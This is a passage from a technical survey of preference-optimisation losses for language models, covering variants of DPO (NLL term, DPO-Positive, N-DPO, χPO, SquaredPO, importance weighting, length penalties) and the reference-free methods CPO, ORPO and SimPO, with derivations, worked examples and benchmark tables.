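The right weight $\alpha$ for the NLL term is also uncertain. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization tried values from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, while Meta used 0.2 for Llama 3. The choice matters more as training goes on. DPO's gradient on the chosen answer's log-probability is $\beta$ times a weighting factor that shrinks as the reward margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this gradient starts at 0.05. For a 50-token answer and $\alpha$ at 1, the NLL term, averaged over tokens, adds a constant 0.02. The two are equal when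 the margin reaches about 1.4, and beyond that the NLL term contributes most of the upward push.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for the term. It starts from a game in which the developer picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the worst reward function for that policy but is penalised for contradicting the recorded preferences. A policy that does well in this game can't depend on high rewards for answers the data do not cover, because the adversary would set those rewards low.

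The adversary's score includes how much better the policy's answers are than the chosen ones, less the usual KL penalty. If the two players can swap turns without changing the result, the best policy for a given reward function is the familiar one from the derivation of DPO, and its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting the chosen answer's reward leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y_w) = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

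The reference model's term is constant, so only the negative log-probability of the chosen answer remains to be minimised. The penalty for contradicting the data becomes the DPO loss. Adding an NLL term to DPO therefore prepares the policy for the worst plausible reward function. Liu and colleagues also point out that changing $\beta$ only rescales each pair's gradient, while the NLL term changes its direction.

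They illustrate this with a version of Xu and colleagues' counterexample, in which the only recorded preference is for $a$ over $b$, and under DPO a bad third answer, $c$, can end up with any share of the probability. With the NLL term, the optimum is to produce $a$ every time. That is the right result here because $a$ is the best of the three, but the optimum would be the same if $c$ were excellent and $a$ were only less bad than $b$.

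The swap of turns also assumes that the set of possible reward functions is convex, roughly meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set, as with linear models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that large language models do not satisfy this condition and proves that the guarantee fails without it. The proof concerns the worst case, so the term may still be useful in practice, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments, which are mixed. In Shi and colleagues' runs, the term had little effect or raised the chosen answers' probability too far, and in Razin and colleagues' safety test, it helped less than filtering the data.

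DPO-Positive, the remedy from *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen answer falls below its starting point. Its penalty sits inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta(y_w))\big)\Big)\Big]$$

If the chosen answer is at least as likely as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. In the example's second policy, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 4. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty lowers the margin by 2, from 0.8 to −1.2, and the loss rises from 0.371 to 1.46. The upward push on the chosen answer is then six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one, until the chosen answer's log-probability returns to its reference value.

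DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred answer's probability falls below its level under the reference model. It targets pairs that differ by a few words, where shared endings lower the probability of both answers. Its weakness is that it penalises even moderate falls, which can be harmless. The penalty is also zero once the preferred answer is at the reference level, so probability taken from the rejected answer can still move to answers other than the preferred one.

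Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) propose holding the pair's total steady instead, in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They reason that if the two answers together keep the probability they had, none of it can leak to text outside the data. Their penalty, which turns DPO into N-DPO, is

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

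The bar means length normalisation, so $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and doesn't become vanishingly small for long answers. N-DPO also normalises the DPO part by length. Im and colleagues trained three models for one epoch on UltraFeedback, then measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

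| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Change on tests, DPO | Change on tests, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

N-DPO wins on both measures for every model, and in the same study it also beat the NLL term and DPO-Positive on AlpacaEval 2. It is less clear how much of this is due to the penalty. Switching the penalty off while keeping length normalisation lowered the win rate by 1.9, 0.9 and 0.7 points. But that comparison, in the appendix, gives N-DPO 29.4% on Llama, while the main results give 25.0%. The abstract also reports a gain of over 20% on Llama, while the main results work out at 15%. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size isn't well established.

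There are also reasons to expect the penalty to have little effect. In the worked example, the two answers' normalised probabilities sum to 0.634 under the reference model, 0.609 under the first policy and 0.540 under the second. Even with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the highest value Im and colleagues tried, the penalty on the second policy is only 0.003, against a loss of several tenths. The penalty becomes substantial only when the sum has changed a great deal. Normalised probabilities are also averages over tokens, so keeping their sum fixed does not keep the actual probability of the two answers fixed.

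The study's more lasting contribution may be its analysis of individual tokens. In Llama 3.1 trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer typically lost about 10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the fall in an answer's probability, which helps to explain how text can improve while chosen answers become less likely. The penalty's gradient is largest on tokens with very low probabilities, so it should reduce the losses on these tokens first. This happened in Llama. In OLMo, the tokens that fell most lost less under N-DPO than under DPO, but the average token lost more. In Mistral, both lost more. N-DPO used about three times DPO's learning rate on all three models, which may explain the larger losses.

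### Strengthening the tie to the reference model

A rare but drastic change adds little to the KL divergence, as in the earlier example of an answer that rose from one chance in two million to 1%. The chi-squared divergence, which averages squared changes in the probability ratio, responds far more strongly:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

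In that example, the single answer adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence, compared with 0.1 to the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues chose the chi-squared divergence because it also bounds how unreliable a learned reward becomes as the policy moves away from the answers used to fit that reward.

They repeated the derivation of DPO with a penalty made of both divergences. The KL part has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, and the algebra then breaks down. The resulting method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward:

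$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

A clipping step also keeps the margin within a fixed range. The mixed penalty limits how much more likely any answer can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as before, compared with around 11 times under the mixed penalty.

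The difference matters most when the learned reward is wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference model gives a decent answer 50% of its probability, a bad answer 5%, and other answers the remaining 45%. The data happen not to cover the bad answer, and the learned reward wrongly ranks it highest. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's target policy produces the bad answer about 94% of the time, while χPO's target policy produces it about 26% of the time and the decent one 72%. DPO's target policy also makes the decent answer less likely than it was under the reference model, even though the data cover that answer.

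The main experiment used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and the Reddit summaries. GPT-4o judged the results, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

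At the usual setting of one epoch with $\beta$ at 0.05, χPO and DPO perform equally well. χPO helps when a developer trains too long or sets $\beta$ too low, because it prevents a complete collapse. It still over-optimises, though, and its win rate with $\beta$ at 0.05 fell by more than eight points between the first and fourth epochs.

The formula suggests one reason. When an answer has become less likely than under the reference model, $z$ is below 1 and soon becomes negligible, so $\phi(z)$ is close to $\log z$ and the loss behaves like DPO's. In the worked example, χPO reduces the first policy's loss from 0.371 to 0.194, because the chosen answer's gain counts for more, but leaves the second policy's loss at 0.371. χPO therefore rewards raising the chosen answer's probability but adds almost nothing to stop the probabilities of both answers from falling.

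In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) looked for a divergence that does discourage such falls in probability. The KL and chi-squared divergences belong to a family in which a function $f$ sets the penalty for each ratio $t$ of policy probability to reference probability. The researchers proved that the DPO loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty applies only to answers in the dataset. In that problem, if some answer outside the dataset looks at least as good as those in it, the best policy lowers the ratio for every answer in the dataset to at most the value of $t$ at which $f$ is lowest.

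For the KL divergence, $f(t) = t\log t$ is lowest at 0.37, so the loss is compatible with every rated answer losing 63% of its probability. The mixed penalty in χPO has its lowest point at 0.57. Pipano and colleagues therefore chose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1. The loss that follows, SquaredPO, divides each answer's $\beta$ by its current ratio:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

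Under SquaredPO, an answer's effective $\beta$ grows as the answer becomes less likely, which constrains the model more strongly to the reference model. The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs and tracked every chosen answer. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The rest didn't necessarily recover, because a rise in any one later epoch excluded an answer from the count. On average, chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though much less than under DPO.

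The win rates against the model's own starting point show the same stability.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoids the decline, but it never gets much above 50%. The experiment shows that SquaredPO does little harm over four epochs, but hardly tests whether a model can learn anything from it. After one epoch, all three methods were within half a point of each other on AlpacaEval 2. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for their own loss, so better results may be possible.

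SquaredPO's stability may come mostly from stopping early. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a fall of 2.7 in the rejected answer's log-probability brings the margin to 4, where the pair has little further effect. DPO would need the two log-probabilities to move apart by 40 to reach the same margin. The loss also stops rewarding increases in the chosen answer once it is 2.7 times as likely as before. If the rejected answer has already collapsed, however, the loss is close to zero and nothing pushes a fallen chosen answer back up. The team says that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but that they have not shown it to be sufficient. They tested performance on one model and one dataset, and trained only small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights.

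Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO loss and change how much each pair counts, in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They begin with what the loss does near the reference model. For a small gap $h = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$,

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h) \approx 0.693 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

The middle term drives learning and the last term acts as a restraint. If the answers were sampled from the current policy, the gradient of the restraint would match that of a KL penalty. The answers in a fixed dataset come from an older policy, so the match gets worse as training continues. In a small simulation with four answers and a low $\beta$, the gradient of the restraint sometimes pointed away from that of the KL penalty.

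Importance sampling is the standard correction for drawing samples from the wrong distribution. It weights each sample by how much more likely it is under the right one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w \log \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

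The cap $\epsilon$ stops a few pairs with very large weights from dominating training, although the paper's equation has a maximum where its text describes a cap. The weight must only multiply the gradient, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss just by making both answers less likely.

As both answers in a pair lose probability, the weight shrinks and the pair drops out of training. In the worked example, the weight is 0.018 for the first policy and about one ten-millionth for the second. The method works as early stopping for each pair separately, which avoids the earlier problem of using one stopping point for the whole dataset. It doesn't undo any damage, and it also drops pairs for which training was going well, like the one in the first policy.

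Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on summaries, with a gold reward model as the judge. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the weighted loss levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 and did not decline over two epochs. χPO did not decline either. DPO, DPO with an NLL term and DPO with a length penalty peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse. The next table gives their results on dialogue. Its first two columns show win rates against the chosen answers in Anthropic's dataset.

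| Method | Judged by reward model | Judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| With NLL term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| With length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| With importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The importance weights improve dialogue results by about three points with both judges. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO, χPO and the weighted loss score within about one point of each other, which is close to the sampling error for 805 questions at such low win rates. The correction also assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. Many popular datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain answers from other models, so the weights correct for the wrong mismatch.

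### Moving the reference model

A developer can also replace the reference model during training. Pang and colleagues used the model trained in each round to write fresh solutions and to serve as the reference model for the next round. GSM8K accuracy rose from 73.1% after the first round to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three.

This loosens the tie to the original model. Under the formula for the optimal policy, each round multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If $k$ rounds all fit the same reward, the result is

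$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{k\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Four rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.1 therefore allow as much movement as one round at 0.025. Replacing the reference model also resets every margin to zero, so pairs that had stopped contributing regain their full weight. Any error in the reward also compounds across rounds.

The procedure is safer than a low $\beta$ because each round uses new data. The pairs come from the current model, so they cover the text it now tends to write, and a correctness check labels them. One comparison suggests that the new data matters. Doubling the number of pairs within a single round raised accuracy only from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round reached 78.0%. But the second round changed the data, the starting weights and the reference model together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the new reference contributed.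 Updating the reference without generating new pairs would loosen the constraint but leave the gaps in the data.

### Penalising length

Park and colleagues' length penalty, often called R-DPO, subtracts a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward before the derivation of DPO begins. The charge then appears as an offset in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

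If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, the pair starts with a margin of 0.5. DPO's weighting factor is then 0.38 instead of 0.50, so the model learns less from the pair. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.62. Pairs in which the better answer is shorter therefore have more influence on training.

The length penalty addresses only one flaw. When Rafailov and colleagues added it to their Pythia runs, quality still rose and then fell. In the dialogue results above, the reward model rated the length-penalised model two points above DPO, while GPT-4 rated it 13 points below. Shorter answers could explain this disagreement if the two judges differ in how much they favour length, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report lengths alongside these scores. Too strong a penalty replaces a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones, and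 a judge with its own length bias is unreliable for choosing the penalty's strength.

Length normalisation removes the need to choose a penalty per token. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model released in November 2026, describes DPO training that uses the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum, with a frozen reference model and $\beta$ at 5. For a 50-token answer, this is equivalent to the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 with the summed log-ratio. For a 500-token answer it corresponds to 0.01, so normalising also loosens the constraint on long answers. SimPO made length normalisation popular, but a developer can adopt it without giving up the reference model, as *Limite 1B* does.

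### What the constraints cost

Constrained training uses some of its computing power on the reference model, which plain DPO needs anyway. The added terms take little computing power because they reuse log-probabilities that DPO has already calculated, so none of the terms in the table needs another pass through a model.

| Addition | Does the added part need a reference model? | New settings to tune | Main side effect |
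|---|---|---|---|
| NLL term | No | Strength $\alpha$ | Imitates chosen answers, good or mediocre |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | Strength $\lambda$ | Resists any fall in the chosen answer |
| N-DPO | Yes | Strength $\lambda$ | Resists changes in the pair's total |
| χPO | Yes | Clipping range | Limits how much rare answers can gain |
| SquaredPO | Yes | None | Stops learning from pairs early |
| Importance weights | Yes | Cap $\epsilon$ | Drops pairs whose answers lose probability |
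| Length penalty | No | Charge $\alpha$ | Can make answers too short |

The reference model needs extra memory and time. With 8 billion parameters, it takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Full fine-tuning of a policy the same size with the usual optimiser needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, so the reference adds roughly an eighth before counting the memory for intermediate results. Lambert mentions a much higher figure of half, which would fit a set-up where the weights take up most of the memory. LoRA doesn't need a second copy, because switching off the added matrices gives back the original model.

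Running the reference model adds about a third to the time of each training step, because it requires an extra forward pass and the backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Caching the reference scores before training removes most of this extra time. The cache holds two numbers per pair, or less than half a megabyte for 60,000 pairs, and the developer can reuse it in every epoch and tuning run. All the losses in the table can use cached scores.

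Cached reference scores can be reused only while the reference model and the answers stay the same. If the reference model changes each round, it has to score the pairs again, and in Pang and colleagues' procedure the model also had to generate about 225,000 new GSM8K solutions per round. A KL penalty on the policy's own samples, as in Song and colleagues' HyPO, takes even more compute because it needs new text throughout training. Nguyen and colleagues say they reweight old answers instead to avoid this computation.

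Tuning may well take more resources than the reference model does. For N-DPO, Im and colleagues list three values of $\beta$, three learning rates and five values of $\lambda$, which makes 45 combinations per model, compared with nine for DPO. Neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy tracks quality, so a developer has to generate and judge text for each combination. Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons, because the method with more settings gets more chances at a good score. SquaredPO has the advantage of adding no new coefficient, but $\beta$ still needs adjusting because the same value has a very different effect than in DPO.

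The remaining drawbacks concern what the model can learn, and here too the reference model and the added terms cause different problems. Staying close to a weak reference model limits improvement. Suppose an excellent answer has one chance in a million under the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum can raise its probability to about 2% at most, while the mixed penalty in χPO allows only about one in 90,000. Huang and colleagues openly accept this trade-off, guaranteeing only a policy about as good as any that the data cover well.

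An NLL term depends instead on the quality of the chosen answers. It needs no reference model, so it can be added to a reference-free objective as easily as to DPO, and a weak starting model doesn't limit it. When the chosen answers were verified solutions to maths problems, the term added 11 points on GSM8K. In Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue test, where the chosen reply was only the better of two, the win rate judged by GPT-4 was almost five points lower with the term than without it.

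## How SimPO and its forerunners remove the reference model

The DPO loss uses the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. A reference-free objective leaves these out and compares the answers using only the policy's probabilities. The idea is about as old as DPO. Liu and colleagues' survey describes two such losses from 2023. SLiC in its original form pushes the chosen answer's log-probability above the rejected one's by a fixed margin. RRHF ("rank responses to align human feedback") compares average log-probabilities per token, without a margin. Both add an NLL term on a good answer.

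SimPO, from 2024, uses DPO's sigmoid, an average like RRHF's and a margin like SLiC's, but no NLL term. CPO and ORPO, from a few months earlier, still relied on that term.

### CPO and ORPO

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) came out of machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used two automatic quality models to check the human translations in a standard dataset. The quality models often preferred the output of GPT-4 or of ALMA-13B, a translation model built on Llama 2, so imitating the human versions would hold a model back. For about 20,000 sentences, the team scored all three translations, took the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one, and trained ALMA further with

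$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log \sigma\bigg(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\bigg)\bigg] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability, so the reference probabilities cancel. The second is an NLL term, which keeps the policy close to the chosen translations.

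Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with a theorem. It shows that if the reference model were an ideal policy, one that matches the distribution of chosen answers exactly, CPO's first term would be an upper bound on the DPO loss plus a constant. But DPO's reference is usually the model that training starts from. If the reference were the ideal policy, a model that matched it would have a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693 on every pair, and further training could lower the loss by moving the model away from the ideal. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to expect CPO to behave like ordinary DPO.

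On translations out of English, CPO raised the average score given by one quality model from 82.7 to 85.7, while DPO lowered it to 82.1. The team had used the same quality models to pick the training data, so it also had four bilingual people rate 400 translations from Chinese. Their average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. It is unclear how much of the gain came from dropping the reference model, because adding an NLL term to DPO also improved its translations significantly, and CPO did worse without its NLL term.

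The choice of rejected answers also mattered. When the team replaced the rejected translations with scrambled copies of the chosen ones, the score for translation out of English reached only 83.1. Any competent model gives scrambled sentences a low probability, so the squeezing effect could explain part of the shortfall. A model also learns less about real translation mistakes from scrambled sentences.

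Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from an observation much like that of Pang and colleagues. When they fine-tuned a small model on the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogues, the rejected answers became more likely as well. Their remedy is a mild penalty on the rejected answer during fine-tuning:

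$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

As in N-DPO, $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main runs, so the NLL term dominates.

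Hong and colleagues chose a ratio of odds over a ratio of probabilities. They argue that a probability ratio requires a more extreme contrast to lower the loss, which could suppress the rejected answer's tokens so far that the text degenerates. If the mean token probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are 0.45 and 0.37, the log probability ratio is 0.20 and the log odds ratio is 0.33, so the odds version reaches a given loss with less separation. This advantage fades at low probabilities, where $1-\bar\pi$ is close to one and the two ratios are nearly equal.

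Using odds also divides each answer's contribution to the gradient by $1-\bar\pi$, where $\bar\pi$ is the mean token probability. This multiplies the contribution by 1.8 when $\bar\pi$ is 0.45 and by 10 when it is 0.9. The ORPO paper describes the factor as amplifying the gradient when the likelihood is low, but the formula amplifies it more when the likelihood is high. ORPO can start from a pretrained model without earlier supervised fine-tuning.

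ORPO's early results against DPO depended on model size. When the models were trained on Anthropic's dialogues, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's in 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion. When they were trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 49% and 58%. These models are all tiny, and the trend did not hold for the larger ones described below.

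### DPO's reward and the likelihood of the text

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) addresses a mismatch in DPO. DPO's implicit reward measures change from the reference model, but the finished model writes its answers without one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, therefore compared how the implicit reward and the average log-probability per token ranked the same UltraFeedback training pairs after DPO. In almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen answer had the lower average log-probability, a mismatch that ranking accuracy alone would not reveal.

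It is less clear whether this mismatch does harm. A language model usually writes an answer by sampling one token at a time, as Meng and colleagues' models did in their AlpacaEval 2 tests, rather than by picking the answer with the highest average log-probability. The average is therefore only a rough guide to what the model will write, though it is commonly used to rank finished candidates, for instance in beam search, which extends several partial answers at once. A mismatch can also be correct by RLHF's own standard, because the optimal policy can still favour the rejected answer if the reference model favoured it strongly enough, as the earlier example from Yang and colleagues showed.

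Meng and colleagues made the average itself the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \beta\, a(y), \qquad a(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dividing by length is essential once the reference model is removed. Suppose a chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and a rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The chosen answer's tokens are more likely on average, but the sums are −160 and −100, so the rejected answer gets a much higher summed score. To reverse that ranking, training has to inflate the probabilities of long answers in general. In DPO, the reference model's sums are about as large, so subtracting them removes most of the effect of length.

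On held-out data, the rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for a model trained with summed rewards and no reference model, 0.59 for one trained with DPO and 0.34 for one trained with SimPO. All three models were trained from Mistral 7B.

### The target margin and the full loss

The second change is a target margin $\gamma$, which the chosen answer's reward has to clear:

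$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

With $\gamma$ at 1, two answers with equal rewards no longer have an even chance of winning. The formula gives the chosen answer only 27%, so the pair keeps a strong influence on training until the policy has separated the two answers clearly. Putting the reward and the margin together gives the SimPO loss:

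$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, a(y_w) - \beta\, a(y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

DPO also has a margin of this kind, hidden in its reference terms. Collecting them turns the inside of DPO's sigmoid into

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

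For the pair in the first worked example, with reference log-probabilities of −60 and −55, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −0.5. DPO requires a smaller margin for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly and a larger one for pairs it ranks well, whereas SimPO requires the same margin for every pair.

The gradient shows what difference this makes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta \left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

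$$s_\theta = \sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) + \gamma\big)$$

At the start of DPO training every pair has a weight of one half, because the policy is still identical to the reference model. SimPO's weights vary between pairs from the first step. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, a pair with average log-probabilities per token of −0.5 for the chosen answer and −2.0 for the rejected one has a weight of 0.12. If the averages are the other way round, the weight is 0.98. SimPO therefore concentrates on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly, while DPO concentrates on pairs whose ranking has not improved since training began.

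SimPO also changes how length affects the gradient. In DPO, every token in a pair has the same weight, so a longer answer has more total influence. SimPO divides each answer's weight by its number of tokens, so both answers have equal total influence but each token in the shorter one counts for more. If the rejected answer is half as long as the chosen one, each of its tokens has twice the weight of a token in the chosen answer.

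SimPO keeps pushing the chosen and rejected answers apart after their gap reaches the target margin. When the chosen answer leads by $\gamma/\beta$ per token, the gradient's weight has fallen only to one half, and it shrinks gradually beyond that, as in DPO. Unlike IPO, SimPO never reduces a lead that has passed the target. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient for individual token scores but describes the push as lasting only until the lead reaches $\gamma/\beta$ per token.

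### A worked example

The next table follows the pair of 200-token and 100-token responses, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Its last column gives the ORPO loss for the same states, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

| State of the policy | Average, chosen | Average, rejected | SimPO rewards | SimPO loss | ORPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.6 and −2.0 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Intended result | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 and −3.6 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
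| Displaced result | −1.8 | −3.0 | −3.6 and −6.0 | 0.22 | 1.82 |

At the start, the chosen answer leads by 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the target, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.6)$, or 1.04, even though the ranking is already right. In both later states the lead is 2.4 and the loss is 0.22. But in the displaced state, the probability of a typical token in the chosen answer has fallen from 45% to 17%. SimPO's loss can therefore fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as DPO's can, because both losses depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

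ORPO does not reward the displaced result, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely. Its preference term improves, but its NLL term rises from 0.8 to 1.8, which outweighs the gain. CPO's NLL term has the same effect. SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, drops the NLL term along with the reference model, so it lacks the part of the earlier reference-free losses that kept the chosen answer's probability from falling.

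Length normalisation changes which kinds of displacement lower the loss. In the displaced state, both answers have lost 200 in summed log-probability, so DPO's margin would still be zero and its loss unchanged. SimPO's loss falls because the rejected answer is shorter and has lost twice as much log-probability per token. If the answers were the same length, both losses would fall when the rejected answer lost more log-probability than the chosen one.

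### Results from 2024

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two set-ups. In the "Base" set-ups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues, then trained it on the UltraFeedback pairs. In the "Instruct" set-ups, they took a finished chat model and had it write five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a small model that compares answers, picked the best and worst. The table compares SimPO with DPO, and its last column shows how much longer SimPO's answers were on Arena-Hard.

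| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), DPO | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | +11% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% | +4% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% | +25% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% | −5% |

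SimPO beat DPO on both benchmarks in every set-up. Its gains on AlpacaEval 2 were 3.8 to 6.4 points, well above the reported standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4. ORPO and CPO both scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups. CPO had the best Arena-Hard score for Mistral-Instruct, but its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's.

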